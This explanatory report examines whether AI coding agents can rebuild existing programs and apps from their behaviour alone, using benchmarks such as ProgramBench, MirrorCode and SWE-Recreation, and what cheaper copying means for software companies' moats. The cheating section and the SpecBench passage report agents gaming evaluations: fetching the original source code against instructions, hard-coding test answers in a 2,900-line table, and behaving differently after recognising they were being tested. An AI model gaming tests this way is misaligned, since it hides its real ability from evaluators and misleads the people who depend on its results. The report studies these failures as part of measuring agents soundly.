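# Will AI coding tools make existing software apps trivial to copy, and what would that do to software moats?

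## What counts as copying an app, and what is a software moat?

An app is a program that people use for a task of their own, such as keeping accounts or talking to colleagues. Programmers write it as source code, the text that a computer turns into a running program. Companies that sell apps usually keep their source code secret. Many now run the program on their own servers rather than give customers a copy, and they rent out access, typically for a monthly fee per user. This is called software as a service (SaaS).

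Writing the code used to take a team months or years. A coding agent can now do much of that work. It is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little or no human help. Chat assistants only offer suggestions, but an agent can inspect a whole project, edit its files and test the result (Malo, Yu and Qiu, *The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026).

People have drawn two conclusions from this. The copying claim is that most existing apps will become trivial to reproduce. The moat claim is that software companies will then lose whatever stops rivals from competing away their profits. In public debate, people often treat the two as one. In *I spent 8 years building Google Sheets*, Lloyd (2026) reports building a working clone of Google's spreadsheet with a team in days and, within a few lines, concludes that apps are "worth less". (Lloyd runs Warp, which sells the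 coding tool the team used.) Lloyd concedes that the clone is not as good as the original, and expects companies with complex business logic or unique data to last.

Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), in *Good news*, take the opposite view. They invest in software companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that the value of these companies was never in their code, because if it had been, free open-source programs or cheap programmers abroad would have put them out of business years ago.

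Making an app easy to copy removes the seller's moat only if the difficulty of writing the code was what kept rivals out. If something else kept them out, a newcomer can have a perfect copy of the app and still sell very little of it.

### Five levels of copying

Copying an app can mean anything from mocking up its screens to building a company that competes with it. A team chat tool such as Slack, where colleagues exchange messages in channels, illustrates the possibilities in between.

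The easiest copy to make is a look-alike screen with the list of channels, the message box and the right colours, where nothing happens when someone presses Enter. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents rebuild apps after using them on screen, does not accept such mock-ups.

The next level is copying the main features, so that a user can open a channel, post a message, reply to one, attach a file and find it all again the next day. Xu and colleagues test at roughly this level. Their judge tries to complete each listed task from start to finish, and anything a task saves must survive a reload. Layout and wording do not matter. But a chat tool has more features than it seems to from outside. Slides from a talk on Slack at QCon, a software conference, mention more than 100 types of event that the server sends to a user's screen, including typing indicators, reactions,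 pins and profile changes.

Behavioural equivalence is a stricter standard, under which the copy must give the same output as the original for the same input, including inputs that hardly anyone tries. *SpecFirst* (2026) defines it for simple command-line programs, which people operate by typing text. Each hidden test pairs an input with the original's output, and the copy counts as equivalent only if it matches on every test. It could therefore pass and still differ from the original on an input that the tests don't cover. ProgramBench is a test of this kind, and its instructions, as reproduced in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), require "every CLI flag, every output format, every edge case". A CLI flag is an option that the user types after a command's name.

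In a chat tool, many of the edge cases involve notifications. Slack used to have separate settings for desktop and phone, and "nothing" on the phone meant something different from "Off" on the desktop. Some people who thought they had switched everything off still got badges inside the app. *Everyone is wrong about that Slack flowchart* (2024) raises the question of whether an alert should disappear from a phone once its owner has read the message on a laptop. It also cites former Slack employees who rank the notification logic among the most complex parts of the code. Someone copying only the main features can settle such questions however they like, but someone aiming at equivalence has to find out what Slack does.

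Matching the original exactly is not always worthwhile, though. InfoQ (2026) reported that Slack has since replaced its four notification schemes with a single model of three options. A faithful copy of the older version would have reproduced a fault that Slack's engineers were trying to remove.

Everything described so far can run on one laptop, but a service that many people rely on cannot. Xu and colleagues exclude multi-user collaboration, payments, real-time data and links to outside systems from their test, because a single machine cannot faithfully reproduce or verify them. Those exclusions cover most of what a chat tool is for. Slack's *Real-time Messaging*, an engineering post from 2023, describes servers that hold connections to tens of millions of clients and deliver messages across the world in 500 milliseconds. When a region fails, the system moves its users to the nearest healthy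 one.

Features that used to work also break as teams grow. According to the QCon slides, in 2015 each Slack login downloaded a snapshot of the user's whole team, which was about 200 kilobytes for a team of 30 and 60 megabytes for a team of 30,000. Someone testing a copy of Slack with 30 colleagues would not run into this problem. Slack had designed its product for teams of hundreds, and had to build a new system that loads data only on demand.

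Customers of a service also pay for a promise that it will be available. Google (2025) guarantees that its office apps will be up at least 99.9% of each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and owes customers credits if it falls short. Such guarantees can be expensive. Slack once gave back $8.2 million for a single quarter after missing a promise of 99.99% (TechTarget, *Slack waters down cloud SLA after $8.2 million payout*). In its later terms, Slack (2024) commits only to "commercially reasonable efforts".

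The last level is a business with customers. Slack's Connect feature lets different companies share a channel. A newcomer can write the code for it, but has no companies to connect. It also lacks a sales force and a place on companies' lists of approved suppliers. Large companies can take many months to put a new supplier through security and procurement reviews, as the start-up investor Elad Gil points out in *Defensibility & Competition*.

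How much a copier must reproduce depends on who is copying. A rival seller needs a reliable service and customers, while a forty-person firm that only wants to stop paying for Slack needs just the main features and one dependable server. Malo and colleagues therefore distinguish three stages: creating the software, making it a viable replacement (good enough for this customer, at a lower total cost than buying), and the customer actually buying less. A copy can reach one stage without reaching the next.

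### Why a software seller needs a moat

Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to duplicate. Economists call the cost of writing it a fixed cost, because it is the same for ten customers or ten million, and the cost of serving one more customer the marginal cost. Varian notes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that a common textbook assumption, a constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost, fits almost no physical product but is the "baseline case" for information goods.

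This makes pricing awkward. In the standard theory of competitive markets, rivals push the price down to marginal cost. Suppose a company has spent $60 million writing a chat tool and, ignoring small hosting and support costs, can serve each additional customer for nothing. If it set the price at marginal cost, it would give the tool away and never recover the $60 million. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997) therefore reject marginal-cost pricing for such goods in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*. With a million customers, the company must collect $60 from each of them over the life of the product to break even. Anything above that is profit, which attracts competitors.

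The incumbent is the established seller, and the entrant is the newcomer who offers a copy. A moat is a lasting reason why entrants cannot compete away the incumbent's profits. The investor Warren Buffett popularized the word. His 2007 letter to shareholders, quoted in Midgard Finance's *Moats & Competitive Advantage*, likens a profitable company to a castle that competitors "will repeatedly assault". A head start that others can close quickly is not a moat. *Non-Code Moats* (2026) predicts that leads based on development speed will close quickly once agents can click through a competitor's app and clone whatever they can reach.

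### The cost of rebuilding as a moat

Coding agents most directly affect one kind of moat, the cost of writing the product again. An entrant must spend some amount F before its first sale, and this cost is sunk, meaning the entrant cannot recover it if the venture fails. If the entrant expects to take in less than F once it is competing with the incumbent, it stays out, and the incumbent can keep its price high. A fall in F therefore makes entry more likely.

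Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, makes this exact with a small model. At a price P, customers buy Q = 1 − P units, so nobody buys at a price of 1. Producing another unit costs nothing. Each firm chooses how much to sell, given what the others sell (Cournot competition). With N entrants beside the incumbent, the price settles at 1/(N + 2) and each firm takes in 1/(N + 2)². So there is room for N entrants only if the cost of entry, F, is below 1/(N + 2)².

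In a hypothetical market, the customer who values an app most would pay up to $100 for it. The incumbent has no competitors, charges $50, and takes in $100 million over the app's life.

| Cost of entry, F | Entrants | Price | Takings of each seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million | 0 | $50 | $100 million |
| $30 million | 1 | $33 | $44 million |
| $6 million | 6 | $12.50 | $6.25 million |
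| $0.6 million | 23 | $4 | $0.64 million |

If the cost of entry falls tenfold, from $60 million to $6 million, this incumbent loses about 94% of its takings. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), which models the supply of free, openly shared software, finds an effect in the same direction, with more projects entering if AI's only effect is to lower development costs.

The condition for entry includes what a newcomer must spend today, but not what the incumbent spent in the past. The money Google spent developing Sheets over the years therefore does not itself protect Sheets. Schmalensee uses this point to choose between two older definitions of a barrier to entry. The economist George Stigler counted only costs that an entrant must bear and the incumbent does not. By that definition, there is no barrier if the incumbent and the entrant each need $60 million, even though the table shows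 that the incumbent is perfectly safe. Joe Bain instead measured barriers by how far established firms can hold prices above cost without attracting entrants, which in this model depends only on F.

F includes all the entrant's sunk costs, and code may be a small part of them. Suppose only $15 million of the $60 million is for code, and the rest goes on making the service reliable and winning customers. If agents cut the cost of the code to a tenth, F falls to $46.5 million. A single entrant would take in $44.4 million, which is less than F, so nobody enters and the price stays at $50. The copying claim can therefore be true in a market where the moat claim is false.

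In the model, every seller's product is identical and customers do not care whom they buy from, so it leaves out most of the other protections.

### Other protections

Immerman and Rodriguez go through the seven in Hamilton Helmer's book *7 Powers*, and Edison's *Seven strategic powers* gives short definitions of several of them. In plain words they are:

- Switching costs: everything a customer spends or risks in moving to another product.
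- Network effects: a product's gain in value to each user as more people use it.
- Scale economies: a cost per customer that falls as the seller grows.
- Brand: a name that buyers trust and will pay extra for.
- Cornered resources: something valuable that rivals cannot get, such as private data.
- Process power: ways of working that a company has built up over years and others cannot quickly learn.
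- Counter-positioning: a business model that the incumbent cannot adopt without hurting its existing sales, so that this one tends to favour entrants.

Gil's list is longer. It adds bundling (selling several products as a package), connections to the customer's other software, long contracts and regulatory approval.

Helmer's seven powers do not include the cost of writing code. Gil does include it, as a "big product footprint" that takes a newcomer too long to match, but he also thinks most SaaS products are easy to clone at launch and build their moats over several years. City AM's *Why network effects, taste, and rails are the new software moats* similarly argues that a competent team could rebuild the features of WhatsApp, Visa and LinkedIn fairly quickly with current tools.

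One part of Immerman and Rodriguez's appeal to history is weaker than it looks. Cheap programmers abroad lowered F, but surviving a fall from $60 million to $30 million is little evidence of surviving a fall to $0.6 million. Open-source software is harder to reconcile with the moat claim, because its code was already free. Immerman and Rodriguez disagree with Lloyd partly about how much of the money a newcomer must spend today goes on code.

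## Can AI rebuild a program without seeing its code?

How far the cost of entry can fall depends partly on whether coding agents can reproduce an existing program. Agents now usually come close with programs that people run by typing commands, and they sometimes match the original on every test. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks published in 2026, ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Both give an agent a working program without its source code, then check whether the agent's version produces the same output.

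### How ProgramBench works

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) chose 200 open-source programs for *ProgramBench* so that they could consult the source code when preparing the tests, then withhold it from the agents. The smallest program has 212 lines of code, the median 8,635 and the largest 2.7 million. They include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. According to *SpecFirst*, the benchmark rates 28 of the programs as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard.

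The researchers had an agent prepare each task. It compiled the source code into an executable, the file that a computer runs. Then it ran the executable with many inputs, recorded what came out, and turned the results into tests. It tracked which lines of the original code the tests ran and wrote more tests to reach the others. The researchers threw out any test that the original program did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

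The agent under test never sees them. It gets the executable, the user documentation and any sample files it could not make itself, such as images. It can run the executable as often as it likes, but it cannot open it to work backwards from the machine code, and it has no internet access. It has up to six hours and 1,000 steps to write a new program, in any language, and a script that builds it.

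Much of the work is finding out what the original does. The manual for a text-search tool will list an option that counts matches, but it may not mention what the tool prints when there are none. The agent has to think of that case and run the original to find out.

### Scores since May 2026

Yang and colleagues call a program "resolved" if the copy passes every hidden test and the agent did not cheat, and "almost resolved" if the copy passes at least 95% of the tests. When they published their results on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models they tried had resolved any program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, had almost resolved six of the 200 programs (3%).

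The zero score lasted less than a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that the model had copied cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. GPT-5.5 wrote its copy in C in one run and in Python in another. The Python run cost $3.17, according to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*.

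Scores have risen steeply since then. The table combines results from the benchmark's own leaderboard, starting with the May version from ProgramBench (2026), and from Vals AI, which tests models independently.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who ran the test | Resolved | Almost resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yang and colleagues | 0% | 3% |
| 11 May | GPT-5.5 | ProgramBench | 0.5% | 13.5% |
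| June | Claude Fable 5 | Vals AI | 2% | – |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Vals AI | 7% | – |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProgramBench | – | 70.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Vals AI | 19% | – |

The October and November figures come from unofficial copies of the two leaderboards. The copy of Vals AI's results matches the company's own pages for the two earlier models, *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which is some reason to trust the copy's last row.

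If these figures are right, Opus 5.5 has almost resolved 141 programs and Fable 5.2 has fully resolved 38. Only 28 programs are easy, so at least 113 of the 141 must be medium or hard. But 59 programs remain below the 95% line, and those could include every hard one. In May, all the models did badly on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, and these totals don't show whether that has changed.

### What "fully resolved" means

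The gap between 70.5% and 19% comes partly from comparing different models run by different testers. But the gap is also wide for a single model. In May, GPT-5.5 reached 95% or better on 27 programs but 100% on only one.

A perfect score is hard to get because one mistake anywhere spoils it. If a copy had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and failures were independent, it would pass them all only 46% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since one bug can break many tests. When Opus 4.7 rebuilt cmatrix, its copy failed 19 tests because of two small bugs, according to BestHub. One bug made the program treat "Green" and "green" as different colour names. A programmer who knew about that bug could fix it in minutes.

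Other near misses may be more serious. A copy can fail 38 of 770 tests and still count as almost resolved, and all 38 could concern one feature the agent left out. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of features that work, and that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

Even a perfect score covers only what the tests reach. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. For FFmpeg the figure was only 46.7%, so a copy could mishandle much of what FFmpeg does without failing a test. Speed and memory use don't affect the score, so a copy that took a hundred times as long as FFmpeg to convert a video could still get full marks.

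The "almost" score is probably the more useful of the two for judging whether AI will make apps trivial to copy, because a rival can launch a product with a few dozen small discrepancies and fix the ones customers complain about. Exactness matters more for a tool in an automated process, where other programs read its output and may break if one column moves.

### MirrorCode and the gotree case

MirrorCode has fewer programs and much larger budgets. The research institute Epoch AI built it with METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own. Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* in April, and the full benchmark followed in June. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities (small tools for handling files and text), interpreters, and programs for cryptography, compression and biology.

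As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but can't see its source code or use the internet. Epoch AI requires the copy's output to match the original's exactly, including error messages, and counts a program as solved only if every test passes. The main difference from ProgramBench is that the agent sees some of the tests, so it can check its unfinished program against them at any time, find out what is wrong and try again. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from it.

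Without hidden tests, an agent could pass by storing the expected answers and looking them up. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models passed nearly all the visible tests in a set of 30 software-building tasks but systematically failed hidden ones. One agent had memorised the test cases in a 2,900-line table.

The best-known MirrorCode result is a copy of gotree, a toolkit that biologists use to edit and analyse phylogenetic trees, which show how species are related. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code in the Go language and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251 in model usage. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

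The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates in a tree. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect and few biologists would notice the difference.

The human figure is an estimate whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end, so it supports only a rough comparison. What the $251 leaves out also matters if the aim is a product and not just a program. The 16,000 lines are less daunting than they sound. They average at most 400 for each of the 40 commands, so gotree may be closer to a collection of small, related tools than to a single intricate program such as an interpreter.

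Larger programs have been harder. MirrorCode includes Pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree but was still working on harder programs when it reached its usage limit. Epoch AI thought it could plausibly finish Pkl with a higher limit, as quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). Epoch AI has since allowed very long attempts, including a run on one of the largest programs that lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Even so, every model failed the most complex tasks in the June results, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*.

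Opus 4.7 led those results with 56%. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to Epoch AI, quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 had reportedly reached 64% on the public leaderboard.

The rise from 56% to 64% doesn't measure progress, because the leaderboard tested Fable 5 on harder programs with a bigger token budget. It drops the small programs and keeps the 15 medium and large ones. Each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The June attempts had no time limit, but were limited to 1 billion tokens on all but the large programs.

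### Why the same model scored 0% and 56%

In results a few weeks apart, Opus 4.7 resolved no programs in ProgramBench but scored 56% on MirrorCode, even though both benchmarks require passing every test. Program size doesn't explain the difference, since gotree, a MirrorCode program, is nearly twice as long as the median program in ProgramBench.

Effort explains some of the difference. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program, against $251 on gotree. ProgramBench's limits were not what held the agents back, since in 98% of runs the agent submitted its work before running out of time or steps. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file.

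An agent that sees no tests has few ways to tell that its program is unfinished. MirrorCode's visible tests show the agent which inputs matter and whether it has handled them correctly. This probably explains much of the difference, though neither group has checked by running the same programs with and without visible tests.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that discovering the original program's behaviour is the hard part. The researchers gave ProgramBench tasks to teams in which a lead agent could hand work to helpers. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers then restricted the helpers to one stage of the work at a time. When the helpers only explored the original and planned, before anyone wrote code, the team scored as well as one that used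 helpers at every stage, at half the cost.

The helper models that explored did not need to be very capable. A team with a strong lead agent and cheap models as explorers achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-strong team did, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the same cheap models wrote code instead, the team did worse than the strong agent working alone.

The pattern changed on Commit0, another rebuilding test, which supplies the file layout, empty functions and the tests. There, helpers were most useful for writing code. So writing the code is the bottleneck when someone has already specified the program. Otherwise, the bottleneck is finding out what to write. SpecFirst applies this idea by having the agent work out a specification as a separate step before coding.

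### Could the agents be remembering the code?

All 200 ProgramBench programs are open source, and half have more than 2,000 stars on GitHub. Much of this code was very likely in the models' training data. If the models are recalling it, their scores would overstate how well they could rebuild a commercial product whose code has never been public.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models were mostly reproducing memorized code by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original's. If they were, all of them should have done worse. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The share of copies written in Python rose from 36% to 51%, and the researchers suspect that the rule pushed some models towards a language that suited them better.

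MirrorCode has a similar safeguard. On its leaderboard, agents generally have to write each program once in Go and once in Ada, which makes up little of models' training data. An agent that remembers gotree's Go code word for word can't paste it into an Ada program.

Rebuilding a program in a different language rules out reciting the original code, but a model that remembers how SQLite organises its data can still use that design. Epoch AI therefore also checked the models for signs that they had memorised particular programs. Agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but Epoch AI says it cannot rule out that it helped.

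Models now score close to the maximum on Commit0, which asks them to rebuild public libraries. Samway and colleagues think this is probably because the models trained on those libraries. Agents would probably do somewhat worse on secret code of the same size and kind, but these trials do not show how much worse.

### Cheating

Agents sometimes look up the answer instead of working it out. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, they told the agents not to cheat and had nine AI judges examine each run. A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% by Gemini 3 Flash. In most of these cases, the agent had looked up the original program's source code. The true rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed with one another on 40–57% of the tasks.

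The main results therefore come from agents with no internet access. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reached a similar conclusion about tests built from public projects after finding that most cheating used the web or the project's stored history.

Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, says the ProgramBench team has since reported cheating even with the internet blocked. On Senior SWE-Bench, a different coding test, Ehrenberg also found signs in 49% of Fable 5's runs that the agent had recognised it was being tested, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. When agents looked for an existing solution, it tended to be in these runs. The latest ProgramBench scores are therefore slightly less trustworthy than those from May, but a jump from 3% to 70.5% is too large to attribute to cheating without strong evidence.

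MirrorCode's scores look safer on this point. Epoch AI moves the finished code to a separate machine without the original program, so the copy can't secretly call the original for answers. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

### What the copied code looks like

The agents in Yang and colleagues' study organized their code differently from human developers. Among copies that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The agents used a median of 3 files, while the human developers had used 15. The agents also wrote fewer functions, which are named blocks of code. Opus 4.7 wrote 29% as many as the originals had, and GPT-5.4 wrote 10%. The agents' functions were longer, by 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

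The copies are probably shorter partly because they lack some of the originals' behaviour, since they could fail up to a quarter of the tests. The comparison also covers mostly small programs, because the agents of May 2026 seldom did well on big ones. The originals in this group are much shorter than the benchmark's median of 8,635 lines.

Users never see how a program is organised, and neither benchmark scores it, but it matters to whoever has to change the program later. Long functions packed into a few files are usually harder to modify safely, although a shorter program also leaves less to read. To find out which effect is stronger, agents would have to be tested on a series of changes to their own copies.

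### How a commercial product differs

In both benchmarks, the agent has the original program on the same machine. It can query the program as often as it likes and gets instant, consistent results. By contrast, someone copying a SaaS product sees only what the seller's servers send to one account.

The copier needs a phone, a laptop and a second user to find out how Slack's alerts behave across the two devices, and must repeat the trial for each combination of settings. If each trial took two minutes, 770 trials would take about 26 hours, which is slow compared with running a command but still feasible for an agent.

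Behaviour the copier can't trigger is a bigger obstacle. A trial account with three users won't show how a service handles huge teams or a failed data centre. An agent using the app's graphical interface also has to find every feature by clicking around, whereas the benchmarks supply a manual.

The copier also can't tell how close the copy is. Yang and colleagues had each program's source code, so they could see which lines their tests missed and write tests that reached most of the program. Without the code, an outsider can test only the cases that someone has thought of. The copy might be 70% or 95% right, and the seller would find out only when customers started using it.

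In other ways, the benchmarks are harder than real copying. The agents work alone and can't use the web or download free libraries. A company that wanted to compete with a commercial video editor could build on FFmpeg instead of rebuilding it, and could leave out the features that few customers use.

The results therefore apply best to software that turns an input into an output on one machine, such as a file converter or a report generator. They are a weaker guide to products like Slack, where what one user sees depends on what many others do and on data that only the seller holds.

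## Can AI rebuild an app by using it on screen?

The agents in ProgramBench and MirrorCode could run the original program, but a rival copying Notion or Trello has only an account and what appears on screen. Coding agents that work from the screen get many features working but complete very few apps. Much of the shortfall comes from features the agents never found.

### How SWE-Recreation works

Xu and colleagues published SWE-Recreation in November 2026. It covers 54 real apps. The 28 websites include Notion, Trello, Google Calendar and Spotify, and the 26 Android apps include the media player VLC and the game Minesweeper. The agent gets a screenshot and the cursor's position, and it can click, type, drag and scroll. It can't read the page's underlying code or the traffic between the app and its server, and nobody tells it which features matter.

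The agent explores the app, builds a copy and checks its own work. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then tests the copy on workflows that the agent never sees. There are 1,446 workflows, about 27 per app, each with steps and an expected result. One might be to create an item and check that it appears in the app's other views. About one in five also require a change to persist after a reload or restart.

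For each list, a person used the app and took 20 to 40 screenshots, GPT-6 Astra drafted workflows from the screenshots, and a second person checked the draft against the live app. The lists therefore cover what a fairly careful user would notice. They are less likely to include obscure cases than ProgramBench's tests, which drew on the source code.

The judge gives 1 point for a workflow that works fully, 0.5 for one that works partly, 0.25 for a placeholder and 0 for one that is broken. For an app with N workflows:

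score = (full + 0.5 × partial + 0.25 × placeholder) / N

The best system in the study scored 0.530, but on average it got fewer than a quarter of an app's workflows fully right. For an app with 100 workflows, its average results would be almost exactly 23 fully right, 52 partly right, 16 placeholders and 9 failures. That earns 23 + 26 + 4 = 53 points, a score of 0.53.

Using an AI judge adds some uncertainty. Four experts reviewed 20 of its assessments and found more than 95% of the judgments correct. That is reassuring, but it is a small check on 5,555 grades.

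### Results

The main comparison covers 42 of the apps: 16 websites and all 26 Android apps. Every app counts equally in the averages.

| Model | Score | Workflows fully reproduced | Workflows reached while exploring | Score on those reached | Exploration time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 0.530 | 22.9% | 38% | 0.598 | 113 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.472 | 18.9% | 35% | 0.560 | 45 min |
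| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.362 | 13.5% | 26% | 0.459 | 90 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.352 | 13.4% | 35% | 0.445 | 29 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 5.2% | 19% | 0.423 | 25 min |

Each model tried each app only once, so small differences between the models could be luck. The times are averages and don't include building the copy. Xu and colleagues set the limits on time and actions so high that the agents generally stopped exploring on their own before reaching them.

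On the websites, the five models did best at browsing and navigation, with an average score of 0.487, and worst at automation, with 0.058. Automation means rules that run at a set time or when something happens. Its score comes from only two apps. One is Trello, where 26 of the 36 workflows concern automation, so Trello's low average of 0.126 is a poor guide to how well agents can copy its boards and cards.

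### What the test excludes

These scores leave out multi-user work, payments, real-time data, outside integrations and AI-generated content. The list of exclusions for the 28 websites has 438 entries. The Android apps, which make up 26 of the 42 apps in the comparison, needed no such list because they all work offline for a single user.

A copy of Trello could therefore score a perfect 1.0 even if only one person could use it. The excluded features need servers, outside partners or other users, so there is no reason to expect agents to build them as well as the rest.

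Other screen-based tests have similar gaps. *RecreationWorld* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba, uses a larger set of 250 desktop, phone and web apps but leaves out any whose core functions need a login or a remote service.

### Finding a feature and building it

A workflow can fail because the agent never found the feature, or because it found it but built it badly. To tell these apart, Xu and colleagues had a model check images from each exploration session for signs that the agent had reached each workflow.

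It found no sign that any of the five models reached any of the automation features. This is probably because automation rules have no visible effect until someone opens a menu and sets one up. Agents did reach some mathematical workflows, but their average score on those was only 0.333. In Desmos Geometry, a drawing tool, moving one point has to move everything that depends on it. Two of the five models had evidently reached a workflow there involving a chain of intersections, but all five scored zero on it.

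These signs of exploration are a rough measure. Kimi K3 reached 38% of the workflows and scored 0.598 on them. Its overall average of 0.530 implies a score of about 0.49 on the workflows it apparently never reached. The sampled images may have missed some of its exploration, or the model may have built the usual features of a calendar or note-taking app from prior knowledge, without looking at them.

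*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes more directly. Three models tried to rebuild 12 web apps, including a team chat app and imitations of Trello and Jira. They had more help than the agents in SWE-Recreation, because they got a short description of what the product does and a text version of each page instead of pixels. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, reproduced 59% of single behaviours and 49% of longer workflows. For the chat app, the figures were 68% and 45.5%.

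The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra sort all 977 failures on single behaviours, using records of what each agent saw and the code it submitted.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never observed the behaviour | 59.2% |
| The agent observed it but did not build it | 1.8% |
| The agent built it, but it looked or responded differently | 11.1% |
| The agent built it, but it led to the wrong state, page or result | 27.9% |

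Agents almost never skipped a behaviour they had seen, but they often got it wrong. In one Trello imitation, GPT-6 Astra's copy let users drag cards but could leave them in the wrong order. After its last relevant edit, the agent had tested other parts of the board but not dragging. A person using the copy would probably notice this mistake within a day, and an agent could then fix it. A missing feature is harder to catch because people are less likely to think of testing for it.

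Games give an even clearer picture because a player has to get through the early levels to see the later ones. *GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven systems could rebuild 100 open-source games after playing them on screen. GPT-6 Astra came first with 55 points out of 100. It earned 70% of the points for what each game shows at the start, but only 46% for everything after that. The four best systems rebuilt about 90% of the gameplay they reached, but they reached at most a quarter of all the gameplay. When they did reach later content, they rebuilt it nearly as well as the early content, so the later levels don't seem to have been much harder to program. The systems also often copied a game's appearance only roughly, even for parts they had seen.

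The agents played very little. Depending on the system, the longest single playthrough typically lasted between 21 seconds and 2 minutes 24 seconds. In 691 of the 700 runs, the agent itself declared the job finished.

A small app is much easier to explore fully. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 25 browser puzzles and board games, such as Sokoban and Connect Four, each at five levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6%, compared with 43% for the next model, and did almost as well on the hardest versions as on the easiest. Opus 4.8 came last in SWE-Recreation, running in the same coding tool. Kimi K3, which came first in SWE-Recreation, scored 12.8% in *GameReplica*, though in a different tool. The scoring methods differ too, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to which model copies software best.

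Even in these small games, Opus 4.8 copied the appearance better than the rules. It scored 93% for appearance, 67% for whether its code followed the game's rules, and 54% for its own written list of those rules. So a demo video of a cloned app can make the copy look more complete than it is.

### Would stronger models and more time help?

Xu and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra only helped write the lists and served as the judge. Its results elsewhere suggest that a stronger model would do better but still fall well short of a complete copy. In *RecreationWorld*, where agents had up to 20 hours per app and could also read structured data about what was on screen, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58% and the next best model 44%. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 90% of the functional tests on 17.6% of the apps, and all of them on 2.8%.

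The agents were better at reproducing what a screen contains than what its buttons do. In one copy of a photo-collage program, pressing Undo after rotating a photo restored the layout but left the photo rotated.

The attempts were cheap compared with normal software development. GPT-6 Astra's game copies cost about $31 each in model usage, and Claude Opus 4.8's attempts cost about $90 per Windows app in one of the Alibaba group's trials. A company could afford to run an agent many times, or to pay someone to point out what the agent had missed.

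Agents may be able to explore more of an app than they usually do. When Lu and colleagues moved GPT-6.1 Sol to a different coding tool, its longest playthroughs roughly doubled in length. Its score rose from 46 to 52, almost entirely because it copied more of the later content. GPT-6 Astra also does well when the task is to explore. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the software around it, on a test of learning unfamiliar environments by interacting with them. If better tools or instructions can make agents keep exploring, scores on copying apps could rise quickly.

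### When the agent gets a written specification

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to explore by giving agents a written description of the software to build, along with an empty folder. One document describes what the program must do, including in unusual cases and when something goes wrong. Another specifies the names of its commands and functions, the inputs they accept and the errors they report. The agent never sees the original program or the hidden tests, and a project counts as solved only if it passes every test.

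GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 projects, for about $81 in total. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. With a different coding tool it solved 12, so the score depends partly on the tool or on chance.

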